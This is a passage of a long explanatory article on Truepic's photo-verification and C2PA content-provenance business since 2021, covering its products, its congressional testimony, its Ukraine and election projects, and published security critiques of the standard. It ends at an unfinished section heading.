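# Truepic since 2021: from photo verification to content provenance and fraud prevention

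## Truepic in 2021: a photo verification company with business customers

Truepic is a software company in San Diego, California. Its products record where and when someone took a photo or video, and make later changes to the file detectable. Insurers, lenders and other businesses pay for the software because they often have to judge a damaged car or a building from pictures sent by strangers. In 2021 Truepic helped found a standards body for its field and raised $26 million, more than twice its previous total.

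### Provenance and detection

There are two ways to check whether a picture is genuine. Detection means examining a finished file for signs of fakery or alteration. Provenance is the file's recorded origin and editing history, and the most complete record begins when the camera takes the picture. Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College and a consultant to Truepic, explained the difference in MIT Technology Review's *Deepfake-busting apps can spot even a single pixel out of place* (2018). A forensic examiner looks for physically impossible shadows or works out how many times software has compressed the file. Verification at capture checks, for example, whether the phone's coordinates, time zone, altitude and nearby Wi-Fi networks agree with one another.

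Truepic built its business mostly on provenance, which depends on standard cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short value that software computes from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different value. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that lets others check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. A certificate is an electronic document from a recognised authority confirming that a key belongs to a particular signer. A Content Credential is a signed provenance record attached to a file under the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Truepic co-founded.

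### A free app and paying insurers

In *Fake Photo Blocker*, Xconomy's report on Truepic's debut, founder Craig Stack traced the idea to everyday deceptions, such as fake pictures of Super Bowl tickets on Craigslist and photos that appeared to be decades old from some applicants to his wife's matchmaking service. Truepic now gives 2015 as its founding year, but its press releases from 2017 and 2018 gave 2016.

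In May 2017 Truepic launched a free public camera app and a software development kit (SDK), code that other companies build into their own apps (Truepic, 2017). It called itself the world's first notary for digital photos. When a user took a picture in the app, the app sent it straight to a Truepic server. The server collected metadata such as the date, time and location, kept a copy of the picture and assigned a six-digit code. The user could then post a watermarked version anywhere, and viewers could use the code to compare it with the stored copy.

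Chief executive Jeffrey McGregor described Truepic's checks in Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*. The server put its own time on each picture, in case the user had reset the phone's clock, and compared the GPS position with Wi-Fi signals and barometric pressure. It also tested whether the camera had been pointing at a flat surface. Truepic added that test because people had started photographing other photographs. Someone could find a photo of a dented Honda online, photograph the screen and send an insurer the resulting image with genuine metadata.

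Truepic used the name Controlled Capture for its method of securing a picture from the moment it was taken. By 2021 the software hashed each file and then sealed it cryptographically together with its metadata, according to *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio* (Wu, 2021), by James Wu, then a principal at Microsoft's venture fund, M12.

Truepic's early users outside insurance included the moderators of Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" interviews, who used the technology to confirm guests' identities, and the Syrian American Medical Society, whose staff documented conditions in the Syrian war (Truepic, 2018). But Truepic earned its revenue from businesses, which paid by subscription, as Xconomy reported at the launch. In Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes* (2018), McGregor said that to reach a mass public, the technology would have to be built into phones' own camera apps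 and social media platforms, which would probably take ten years. Truepic had therefore started with industries that were willing to pay at once.

The free app was probably never Truepic's main commercial product. No available source gives a date or reason for its end. *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019), a study of capture tools by the human rights organisation WITNESS, lists Truepic as the only one of the tools without a free version. That conflicts with an undated interview at Wharton's Mack Institute, from before C2PA existed, in which Truepic's Sherif Hanna described a free app that anyone could download. By September 2021, Wu was calling Truepic Vision, the platform businesses use to request and receive pictures, the company's flagship product. Today's Vision app is free to download but works only for people who have received a link from a client company, according to Truepic's help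 site.

### A standard shared with much larger companies

In February 2021 Truepic founded C2PA with Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft. C2PA took over the technical work of two older projects. Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative aimed to let creators attach their names and editing history to their work, while Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led, dealt with news. C2PA (2021) planned one open specification for both, covering what information a file should carry, how software should store and display it, and how a reader could recognise tampering. It published a draft that September and the first finished version in January 2022.

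Truepic was by far the smallest of the six founders, with 25 employees at the end of 2018. Under the charter of the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the project, each member company has one vote on the steering committee, so Truepic's vote counted as much as Microsoft's. The committee tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a three-quarters majority.

Hanna had explained in the Mack Institute interview why a company with patents would want an open standard. A photo passes through an image sensor, a phone chip, an operating system, an app and a browser before anyone sees it. Different companies make each of these, so a proprietary system would never work across the whole chain. Truepic had already begun working with the chipmaker Qualcomm so that phone manufacturers could offer verified capture in the ordinary camera app. Because the standard was open, competitors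 could issue Content Credentials too, so Truepic had to compete on the security of its capture method and on the products it sold around the standard.

At the founding, McGregor said that Truepic had been built on the principle that provenance was "the only viable, scalable long-term solution" to distrust online. But the company had also worked on detecting fakes. In June 2018 it announced that it was developing its own analysis to identify deepfakes, and in December it bought Fourandsix, which Farid had co-founded and whose Izitru software looked for alterations in existing photos. Axios reported that Truepic needed a way to check pictures people had taken without its technology.

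### The $26 million round

On 14 September 2021 Truepic (2021) announced its Series B, the second of its main venture funding rounds. M12 led the round, and Adobe, Sony Innovation Fund, Hearst Ventures and individuals from the investment firm Stone Point Capital also took part. Wu joined the board. Adobe and Microsoft (through M12), two of the five organizations that had co-founded C2PA with Truepic, now had a financial stake in the company, so their praise for it in the announcement came from investors.

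Truepic said it would use the money to spread its camera technology across apps and smartphones worldwide. Part of it would go towards an SDK for mobile developers, with a test version due by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Truepic raises $26M to fight deepfakes and image fraud*. Truepic had offered an SDK since 2017. The new one, released as Truepic Lens, followed the C2PA standard.

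Truepic's existing business differed from the plan. The company counted more than 100 "enterprise customers and partners", a phrase that does not specify how many were paying. Those it named were mostly financial: the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, the insurer Palomar, the small-business lender Accion Opportunity Fund and the outsourcing firm EXL, along with Ford and the United Nations Capital Development Fund. These organisations need pictures from people they deal with, and they had little to do with the spread of false images on social media.

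Truepic also reported that its revenue grew by more than 300% in 2020, or roughly quadrupled. The company did not publish the starting figure. This could mean growth from $250,000 to $1 million or from $5 million to $20 million, so the percentage shows rising demand but not the size of the business. The year was also unusual. *Truepic raises $26m in Microsoft-led funding round to fight fake images*, a Bloomberg report published by BusinessLIVE, linked the company's growth to the rush to digital finance during the Covid-19 pandemic.

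Independent evidence from the following year suggests that Truepic chose its customers sensibly. For *AI Startups and the Fight Against Mis/Disinformation Online*, Schiffrin, Beg and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 small companies in the wider field, most of which used AI to find false content. The researchers saw little sign of a consumer market. Google and Facebook preferred to build their own tools, and more than half of the companies had turned to selling to businesses and governments. Only four startups in the field, including Truepic, appeared to have raised more than $10 million since 2019. Mounir Ibrahim, a Truepic executive, said the platforms lacked interest because fighting misinformation was "either not part of their business model or antithetical to it."

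Truepic still put its camera technology first in its public messaging, introducing itself in the announcement as "the world's leader in secure camera technology" and giving its goal as "a shared sense of visual reality across the internet". Fraud prevention later became the main message, but fraud already came up in 2021. McGregor spoke in the same release of a fight against "visual deception and fraud", and Wu expected provenance to become part of how large companies manage fraud.

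### The case against detection

The investors were also backing a prediction that tools for detecting manipulated media "will fall flat" as forgers improve, as Wu put it in the announcement. McGregor told Axios that detection after capture was "not a viable path forward" because it could not scale. Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes* repeated the remark.

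Hanna had given the fullest version of the reasoning. A detector has to estimate from the pixels whether someone has altered a picture, and AI keeps getting better at producing realistic pixels. Some manipulation, such as changing a photo's date or location, doesn't affect the pixels at all. A signature check avoids both problems because it tests whether the file still matches what the camera software signed, regardless of how realistic the picture looks. To get past it, a forger would need to steal a signing key or fool the camera, and a better image generator wouldn't help.

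That is a good argument for signed files, but it doesn't apply to unsigned ones, which in 2021 were nearly all files. Truepic reported that it had verified millions of photos and videos in total, while MIT Technology Review had put the number of photos uploaded to the web at two billion a day. A newsroom or social network that receives an unsigned video still has to decide what to do with it. Facebook, Google and startups such as Sensity were working on detection for this reason, whatever its long-term prospects.

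Treating unsigned files as suspect would be the wrong way to close the gap. WITNESS warned about this in 2019, when signing tools were still rare. People with old phones or poor connections might be unable to use these tools, and carrying one can be dangerous for someone recording abuses under a repressive government. If courts and editors came to expect a mark of authenticity, the people with the most important footage could be the least able to supply it.

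In Truepic's own practice, the two approaches are also harder to separate than the pitch suggested. A signature can prove that a picture came unaltered from a certain camera, but the picture may still be of a computer screen. The test for flat surfaces, which Truepic runs when the picture is taken, is a form of detection. Wu mentioned in the post welcoming the company to M12's portfolio that it also used detection algorithms to find later manipulation.

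Microsoft's researchers returned to the subject in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). They examined provenance records, watermarks (marks hidden in the content) and fingerprints (stored values by which software recognises a copy), and concluded that no single method can prevent digital deception. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet* reported that only 20 of the 60 combinations of these methods they modelled allowed high-confidence authentication, and that those 20 needed either a valid Content Credential whose hashes matched the file or a watermark that led to one. This supports part of the 2021 argument, that strong proof requires a signed record of origin. It does not test the prediction about detection, because the 60 combinations did not include software that looks for fakes.

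The missing signatures matter much less to an insurer than to a newsroom. The insurer can send a customer a link, require that the photos come through Truepic's camera, and ask for new ones if they do not. The insurer controls how customers take the pictures, so every picture in the claim has a record of its origin. Nobody has that control on the open internet, where Truepic would depend on other companies to put secure capture into their own apps and devices.

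## Truepic Lens and the tools for signing photos, video and AI output

Truepic Lens, a software development kit (SDK), was the company's main attempt to get its camera into other companies' products. Developers add it to an existing iPhone or Android app, and the app's users can then take pictures with Truepic's camera without installing a separate app. TIME magazine named Lens one of the Best Inventions of 2022. When Truepic (2022) announced this in November, it expected demand from financial services and from marketplaces where private sellers deal with strangers. It named no company that had already built Lens into an app, but it described demonstrations with Microsoft and Adobe of how files could pass between those companies' C2PA tools and Truepic's. One early use of Lens was documenting war damage in Ukraine.

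Lens uses C2PA's format to store the record in the file, so any company's C2PA software can read it. The 2017 app relied on copies on Truepic's server.

### The signing tools

Truepic also built tools for the many files that do not start in a phone camera. Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit* describes a command-line program for signing files on a company's own servers, kits for signing on iOS and Android, and a code library for phone and camera chips. These tools can sign filtered, uploaded or AI-generated media as well as new photos. Their signatures show who signed a file but, unlike a signature from Lens, are not evidence that a camera took the picture.

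The mobile kits replace each phone's signing key and certificate every day. A stolen key therefore casts doubt only on the pictures one phone signed that day, rather than on every picture signed over the years, as it would if a company kept using the same key.

Truepic also runs its own certificate authority, which issues signing certificates. A customer applies, Truepic assesses the intended use, and the customer can then sign with Truepic's tools or anyone else's. In *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates*, Truepic put the cost of setting up a private authority at five to six figures. Truepic Display shows viewers a file's history, and customers can adapt it to their own websites.

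Truepic gives no launch dates for most of these tools. Its certificate authority was operating by 2024, when the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, used it in a trial with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada.

Because the C2PA standard is open and Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative gives away signing software, customers could do much of this without paying Truepic. Truepic compared itself to Red Hat, which sells a supported version of the free Linux operating system. Truepic's customers pay for key management, device checks and support when signing fails.

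Truepic's deepest integration into phones was with Qualcomm. In Qualcomm's *Trust what you see*, an interview from the 2024 US election campaign, McGregor described how a proof of concept had grown into a signing system for the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a chip for expensive Android phones. Signing happens in the chip's Trusted Execution Environment, an area isolated from ordinary apps, which makes the keys harder to tamper with. Phone makers would get the feature nearly ready to use. McGregor said Truepic was still working to get it into the flagship phones built on that chip. The interview mentions no phone that had shipped with it and gives no evidence of how many people had taken pictures with it.

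### One photo from capture to check

Suppose an online marketplace has built Lens into its app, and a seller photographs a bicycle.

1. Lens checks the phone, the picture's metadata and the original pixels for signs of tampering.
2. The software writes down a set of statements: that it created this picture, at this time and place, on this device. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types of statement. Only two are compulsory. One records what someone did to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the statements to the file.
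3. To make that tie, the software computes a hash of the photo and includes it among the statements.
4. The software signs the whole set with the phone's key. The statements, the hash and the signature make up the manifest, the data package that holds one Content Credential, and the software embeds it in the photo.
5. A time-stamping authority, a service that vouches for the time, confirms that the signed photo existed at that moment. Truepic runs one of these too. Certificates expire, and the stamp shows that the signature dates from before the expiry. A phone without a connection can get its stamp later, but only while the certificate is still valid.
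6. The marketplace crops the picture. If its editing software follows the standard, it checks the first manifest, records the result and adds a second manifest with a new hash and signature. The second manifest lists the original photo as its "parent".
7. A buyer opens the picture in a checking tool. The tool computes the hash again, compares it with the signed one, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on its trust list, the list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. If everything fits, the buyer sees when and where the seller took the photo and that someone later cropped it.

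If the seller then repaints the rusty frame in an ordinary photo editor, the check fails, because changing even one byte of the protected data is enough. The buyer learns that the file changed after signing, but not how or why. The check also fails if a website shrinks the photo to save space and doesn't sign the change.

A screenshot of the bicycle photo is a new file without the manifest, so the checking tool finds no credential. As a partial remedy, C2PA lets the signer store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hide a watermark in the picture that leads back to that copy. Software can also search by fingerprint, but this search can return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

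The hardest case is a seller who photographs a neighbour's better bicycle, because the photo is unaltered and the signature is valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature certifies which key signed the metadata and that the metadata has not changed since, but not that its statements are true. C2PA also says that credentials do not indicate whether something is true. Even if every statement in the manifest is accurate, the buyer can be cheated, because none of them concerns who owns the bicycle.

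### Labelling AI output

In the 2022 announcement, weeks before ChatGPT's release, McGregor presented Lens as a response to synthetic media. The standard needed little adaptation for AI. An image generator can sign its output as a camera does, with a statement that AI made the picture, and the manifest can list the user's prompt as an input. Truepic's command-line tool signs and labels each file as the model outputs it.

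Truepic lists three such projects. It worked with the production studio Revel.ai to publish what it called the world's first authenticated deepfake, a video whose credential discloses that it is synthetic. It added credentials to more than 30 deepfake videos for researchers at the MIT Media Lab. It also ran a public demonstration on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Truepic's certificates and command-line tool signed the generated images, and the company Steg.AI added watermarks. These were small showcases that provide little information about sales.

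OpenAI was a far larger user. It began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*. Truepic's certificate authority had issued certificates for DALL·E and ChatGPT, according to *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a post on forensic researcher Neal Krawetz's blog. Truepic vouched for the key, and OpenAI signed the images. OpenAI has since joined C2PA's conformance program itself. Truepic also wrote that companies adopting its C2PA tools would be "joining the ranks of Google, Meta, OpenAI, LinkedIn, and others", but those companies used the standard and were not necessarily Truepic's customers.

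This kind of label depends on the cooperation of whoever makes the image. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as a photo can use a generator that does not sign its output, or remove the manifest. The label helps honest users and platforms sort what they receive, but a missing label doesn't mean a picture is real.

### C2PA 2.0 and the meaning of "creator"

In January 2024 C2PA released version 2.0 of its standard, and Truepic said it was the first company to support it. The new version limited "creators" to hardware and software. In the bicycle example, the credential can record that the marketplace's app made the photo, but the core standard no longer covers who took it. Names of people and organisations moved to a separate extension, with independent trust lists for industries such as news and advertising.

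This made the core credential narrower and easier to defend. Software can record which app produced a file, but someone has to check a photographer's identity to confirm their name. The change suited Truepic, whose products mostly collect evidence about devices. It also created work for certificate authorities, since a news trust list needs someone to issue certificates to publishers. In the IPTC trial, an early case, the certificates confirm that a file comes from the BBC, for example, but are not a judgment of the BBC's journalism. IPTC later added a second authority, GlobalSign, and opened the list to any organisational certificate that complies with C2PA's rules, so Truepic was no longer the sole supplier.

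### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone with the right software can create a certificate authority and issue a certificate in any company's name. Krawetz did this as a demonstration, and wrote that Truepic had used "the same approach" to set up its own root certificate, from which all its others derive. He wanted C2PA to rely on the database of authorities that web browsers use. C2PA answered that its certificates are of the same well-tested type as the browsers' and that it keeps its own list of authorities because provenance is a different problem. Krawetz was right that checking a signature mathematically cannot distinguish a reputable authority from an invented one, so the protection depends on the list and the rules for getting onto it.

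Those rules were informal for years. C2PA maintained an interim list internally until it launched its conformance program in June 2025. Makers of signing and checking tools and certificate authorities can apply by signing a legal agreement and submitting evidence, and C2PA publishes the names of those it accepts. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a conforming signing product must use a certificate from an authority on the official C2PA trust list, and a conforming checking tool must consult that list. C2PA retired the interim list at the end of 2025.

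The program also grades the security of signing products on two levels, and the certificate records the grade. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Sherif Hanna, one of the three leaders of the task force behind the program, had earlier argued for an open standard on Truepic's behalf and by then worked at Google.

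It is unclear how strictly C2PA checks applicants. C2PA says publicly that an administering authority vets each product. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a talk given shortly before the launch, says that participants in the first phase would attest to their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly.

Truepic's own standing in the program is unconfirmed. It advertises "full compliance with C2PA-mandated certificate authority requirements" and says that pictures signed with its certificates raise no warning in the Content Credentials Verify tool. Neither statement means that Truepic is on the official trust list, and it does not claim a place there for its authority or for Lens on its pages about certificates and signing tools. A conforming checking tool will not trust a customer's signature if the certificate's issuer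 is missing from the lists the tool accepts. Truepic also called its authority the "first and only" one built for C2PA and open to businesses. By November 2025 it had a much larger competitor, DigiCert (2025), which was among the first authorities on the official list.

### What security researchers found

In September 2025 C2PA acknowledged that it had never requested an independent review of its specifications, though others had published some. The most thorough review, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026), came out the following April and examined the standard, several checking tools and the conformance program. The team was mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They concluded that C2PA did not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism,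 financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Their main findings concern the standard, and some of them could affect Truepic's files too:

- **Time stamps.** The signed data does not refer to the outside time stamp, so someone can replace the stamp without detection. Truepic's files use such stamps. But Lens also records the time of capture, and Truepic's *Lens Documentation* says that the seal covers all of a photo's metadata. If so, a false stamp would not alter the capture time inside.
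- **Unprotected parts of a file.** The standard lets a signer leave some data outside the hash, for instance so that people can later remove their location. The researchers changed the GPS position in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming tool displayed the false position without a warning. A Lens photo should resist this if its seal works as documented.
- **Cancelled certificates.** After someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later one of Adobe's checking tools still called the signature valid, while another company's tool called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA recommends that signers include a certificate's status but does not require tools to check it. Truepic's daily change of keys reduces this risk without removing it.
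- **Expiry.** An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The researchers also criticised the conformance program for certifying products without examining their functions or source code. They named no Truepic product in their summary, so it doesn't show whether their criticisms apply to Lens. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, released in January 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues wrote that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

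Disagreement between checking tools is a serious problem for pictures shared online, because each viewer may use a different tool. It matters much less to an insurer that inspects its photos on Truepic's own platform.

The second major finding, in August 2026, was that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign a picture the camera never took. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, the security researcher David Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image with a valid credential that presented it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera, an app that had the highest security grade the conformance program offers. He did this without breaking the cryptography or extracting the signing key. He argued that nobody could realistically fix the problem on existing devices. Google acknowledged the weakness and classed a fix as infeasible. It also appears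 to have removed the "captured with a camera" label from a forged video that Buchanan had posted on YouTube.

Buchanan's demonstration used Pixel Camera, not Lens. But he wrote that C2PA camera apps on Android depend on the phone's own security reports to confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Truepic lists the same kind of device check, called attestation, among its advantages over the basic standard. If Lens relies on those reports alone, a compromised phone could defeat its check too. The weakness matters most when the phone's user has a reason to lie, as in a fraudulent insurance claim.

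## Deepfake policy, elections and war documentation

ChatGPT and the new image generators made synthetic media a political issue in early 2023, and Truepic began to describe itself in grander terms. In 2021 it had led with "secure camera technology", but on 27 March 2023, when it announced a project with Microsoft in Ukraine, it called itself the "provider of authenticity infrastructure for the Internet" (Truepic, 2023). Nine days later Hendrix (2023), in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, wrote more carefully that the firm "aims to provide" such infrastructure. Truepic (2023) still used the phrase on 26 September, when it joined a synthetic media framework run by the non-profit Partnership on AI.

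The word "infrastructure" fits Truepic's work issuing signing certificates and working with a chipmaker. It fits less well what most of its named customers were buying, which was a way to check photos. By 2024 the wording was plainer. A June 2024 headline on Truepic's press page used the phrase "Content Authenticity Platform", and the company's spokesman described it to both houses of Congress as a technology company concerned with authenticity and transparency in digital content.

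### Truepic before Congress

That spokesman was Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's head of public affairs and a former American diplomat. On 8 November 2023 he told a House subcommittee that he had watched protesters in Damascus risk beatings to film the violence. Later, at the United Nations, he saw governments dismiss similar footage as fake. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), he calls this tactic by its usual name, the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss a real video as fake. Labels on AI images don't help the person who filmed it prove that it is real, so the liar's dividend is probably the best argument for signing real pictures too.

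Ibrahim wanted more hearings to educate the public and spoke well of laws that encourage transparency about digital content. He also suggested that the government add Content Credentials to its own communications, saying it could reduce costs and fraud just as private companies do. Under questioning, he encouraged lawmakers to look at how AI companies could mark everything their models produce. Truepic sold tools for marking both kinds of content. He did not present provenance as a complete solution, and said there was "no silver bullet".

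Another witness, David Doermann, doubted how much a legal requirement would achieve. Doermann, a computer scientist who had managed research programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that people who make malicious deepfakes would ignore a disclosure rule and could forge the marks, including the traces that a particular camera leaves in its pictures. He was no more hopeful about detection, which he put at "85 percent maybe". Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights group WITNESS, wanted AI content to carry provenance. He also wanted federal money for detection because journalists and election officials lacked reliable tools.

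Gregory also said that neither approach does much about sexual deepfakes, which made up more than 90% of deepfake videos online according to another witness, law professor Spencer Overton. These videos harm the women in them even when every viewer knows they are fake. Ibrahim had suggested that marking the output of image models could help police trace such pictures. But he acknowledged that many of these pictures come from open-source models, and anyone who runs such a model can remove the marking step.

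A year later, Ibrahim was emphasising business more. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing on 19 November 2024. In it, his written examples of Content Credentials in use began with companies that verify buyers of credit reports, followed by insurers. He named Equifax, TransUnion, Dun & Bradstreet, USAA and Jewelers Mutual among Truepic's partners. He also said that deepfake phishing scams had reportedly grown by 3,000% in a year and deepfake incidents in financial technology by 700%, but gave no baseline for either figure. Truepic's account of the hearing lists insurance claims, banking audits and digital identities before evidence from conflict zones.

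At the hearing, Ibrahim asked Congress to fund public education and academic research on provenance. In written answers afterwards, he suggested that Congress could also offer companies grants or tax incentives to invest in fraud prevention, and set aside money for agencies such as the Small Business Administration and FEMA, which handles disaster relief, to adopt the same technology. Taxpayers might well gain if FEMA caught more faked damage claims. But Truepic sells this technology to lenders and insurers, so the proposal would have subsidised the kinds of companies that already buy from it and made the government a new customer.

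He acknowledged that credentials are easily lost when a file moves to a platform that does not support them, and said people should not treat them as "stamps of blind trust". Dating sites, home rental sites and other consumer platforms, he said, had so far lacked a financial reason to adopt them. He added that software can often detect a photo of a screen but cannot reliably detect a recording of another recording. Truepic therefore offered credentials for real audio only in closed systems, where a business treats them as one piece of evidence among several.

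Hany Farid, by then a professor at Berkeley, gave provenance its strongest support. He said that signing files at the point of creation was the only technology that worked at the scale of the billions of files that go online every day. Detectors reached 90 to 95% accuracy at best, and a social media post has much of its effect within a minute. He also warned that credentials were "not bulletproof" and that people would attack them. Farid knows the subject as well as anyone, but he was not impartial, because he had past business ties to Truepic.

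The clearest disagreement was over whether the law should require platforms to display Content Credentials. Senator Ben Ray Luján put the question in writing to Ibrahim and Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports. Brookman favoured a mandate. Ibrahim replied that it was "essential" for platforms to pass the information on, but did not say the law should require it. He had presented his proposed financial incentives as a way to avoid new mandates, and he told the senators that the EU's AI Act might go too far for Americans.

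Brookman also doubted that mandates would stop dishonest users, who he expected would strip out the hidden marks or turn to tools outside the law's reach. He cited advocates who oppose such rules for that reason, but he still thought it worth binding the companies that obey the law.

Congress acted first on intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Provenance helps least with this problem, because a victim does not need to prove where the picture came from.

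### War damage in Ukraine

Ibrahim mentioned Ukraine to the House as an example of Truepic's technology in use. Project Providence, a pilot that Truepic and Microsoft announced in March 2023, combined Truepic's camera SDK with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It was meant to keep a picture's credential intact from capture through storage to display, where viewers could see the picture's time, date, location and source. People working with a Ukrainian NGO, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, used the system to photograph damage to cultural sites and infrastructure in Kyiv and its suburbs, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy. The work was part of a programme funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The NGO hoped the pictures would support claims for reparations and help with rebuilding.

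The main figure for the project's scale, more than 500 documented attacks, comes from the Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, a case study that Truepic itself submitted. The figure measures how much the project recorded. The case study describes the records as meant to support prosecutors, but it is unclear whether any court has relied on the pictures.

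The Anti-Corruption Headquarters' *The struggle to preserve the historical memory of Ukraine*, which cites figures from May 2024, gives the users' perspective. The group was still recording damage with what it called "the 'TruePic' app from Microsoft", which it valued for storing metadata that could serve as evidence. The article also ranks Ukraine's regions by number of damaged heritage sites, with Kharkiv the worst at 279. These totals came from regional governments, and three regions refused to supply any, citing national security. The app could not have replaced that count, since some damaged sites were in occupied territory where nobody could go to photograph them.

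If Russia denied that a museum was in ruins on a certain day, a signed photo would be much harder to dismiss than an ordinary one. But a prosecutor would need other evidence to prove whose shell had hit the building.

Whether the project continued after 2024 is uncertain, and USAID stopped running foreign aid programmes in July 2025. According to Ho's *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, the Ukrainian prototype led to Microsoft's Content Integrity Suite, a set of tools for adding and reading Content Credentials. In October 2024 Microsoft was offering a private preview to political campaigns, election bodies and journalists. Truepic supported the effort as an extension of the Ukrainian work and also signed an accord among technology companies against deceptive AI in elections.

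### Three election projects

In June 2024 Truepic announced that its platform had helped Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, verify more than 8,000 candidates for office to make them harder to impersonate. This is the largest figure given for any of the public-interest projects, but it counts completed checks, not how many impersonators were stopped or would have tried. The project resembled Truepic's commercial work because Ballotpedia needed to know that the people it dealt with were real, much as Equifax needs to know who is buying its credit reports. It did not depend on a social network preserving provenance data.

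The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, worked on news coverage instead. In May 2024 it announced that media covering Mexico's elections, with the Canadian broadcaster CBC and a partner called Obturador, would use content authenticity tools. In January 2025 it opened an online archive of signed coverage from major 2024 elections, where researchers and reporters can find pictures with their records intact. The archive opened too late to help voters decide what to believe during those campaigns. It is unclear how large the archive is or whether it includes later elections.

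The third project applied Ibrahim's suggestion to the House that government should sign its own communications. On 13 January 2025, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic to put Content Credentials on images from his office, which oversees the state's elections. A fake image in the office's name would lack the signature, but this helps only if people know that real images carry one and check for it.

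There is at least one independent test result for Arizona. The unchanged image that failed its check after a year in Golaszewski and colleagues' tests came from an Arizona government pilot, very probably this one. That is a poor result for an office that has to keep election records for longer. It is unclear whether the office still signs its images.

### What platforms do with a credential

The Partnership on AI case study distinguishes indirect disclosure, the signed data in a file that software reads, from direct disclosure, the notice a person sees. Social media platforms have to turn the signed data into a notice, and Ibrahim told the Senate that this was beginning to happen. He wrote that LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook would recognise the Truepic certificate behind OpenAI's images and alert viewers that AI had made them. He also reported that in October 2024 Truepic had produced the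 first YouTube video with Content Credentials showing viewers that it came from a camera.

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and none of them preserved the credential. A September 2026 study had somewhat better results, with four platforms labelling 61% of the files that carried signals of AI origin.

The 61% counts files that were labelled, not files that kept their credentials, so it does not mean that credentials survived better than in the Post's test. A platform can read a credential, label the picture as AI-made and then discard the credential. Its users then cannot check who signed the file, and the next website to receive it gets no credential. About two in five files went unlabelled, even though these were the easy cases, in which the maker had marked the file and nobody had tried to hide it.

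Both tests used AI content, so neither measured how platforms treat the credential on a real photo. Truepic's camera produces this kind of credential, and a photographer in Ukraine would need it. A platform that shows only an "AI" label does not help that photographer rebut an accusation of fakery.

Some of the platforms' reluctance may be reasonable. On the day of the Senate hearing, the Partnership on AI published case studies by Truepic, Meta, Microsoft and others. According to the summary on Truepic's press page, these organizations had trouble separating images that AI had edited from images it had generated, and worried about "label fatigue". If every photo sharpened by a phone gets an AI label, people will stop reading the labels. But these concerns do not explain why a platform would delete the underlying record, which it could keep without showing it to everyone.

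### Privacy and the pressure to sign

A record of where and when someone took a picture can also help a government find that person. Gregory told the House that provenance should be about how people make media, "not the who", and that systems should not collect identifying information by default. He gave the example of a political satirist who uses AI to alter a video. Viewers may need to know that the satirist used AI, but they do not need the satirist's name, which would be dangerous to publish in some countries.

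Defenders of the standard have a fair answer to objections about data, because the core of C2PA no longer covers people's names and a signer can allow a location to be removed later. When Luján asked whether the system should remain voluntary, Ibrahim said that anyone taking a real picture should be free to decide whether to add credentials. He treated AI generators differently because the company signs all their output automatically.

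A harder worry to answer is that attaching credentials will stop being voluntary in practice. Andrew Jenks, who was Microsoft's director of media provenance and the chair of C2PA, told Ho that people may become more sceptical of material without provenance information. Ibrahim suggested to the senators that social media companies could design their algorithms to show people transparent content "without suppressing anything else". But ranking signed posts higher in a feed would push unsigned ones lower, including those from people who left the credential off for their own safety.

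Removing the sensitive details does not fully solve this. Someone filming abuses in an occupied town has good reason to delete the location, but the video is much less useful as evidence without it. This trade-off was easier for Truepic's Ukrainian partners because they were mostly photographing buildings, in areas their own government held.

### What the labelling laws require

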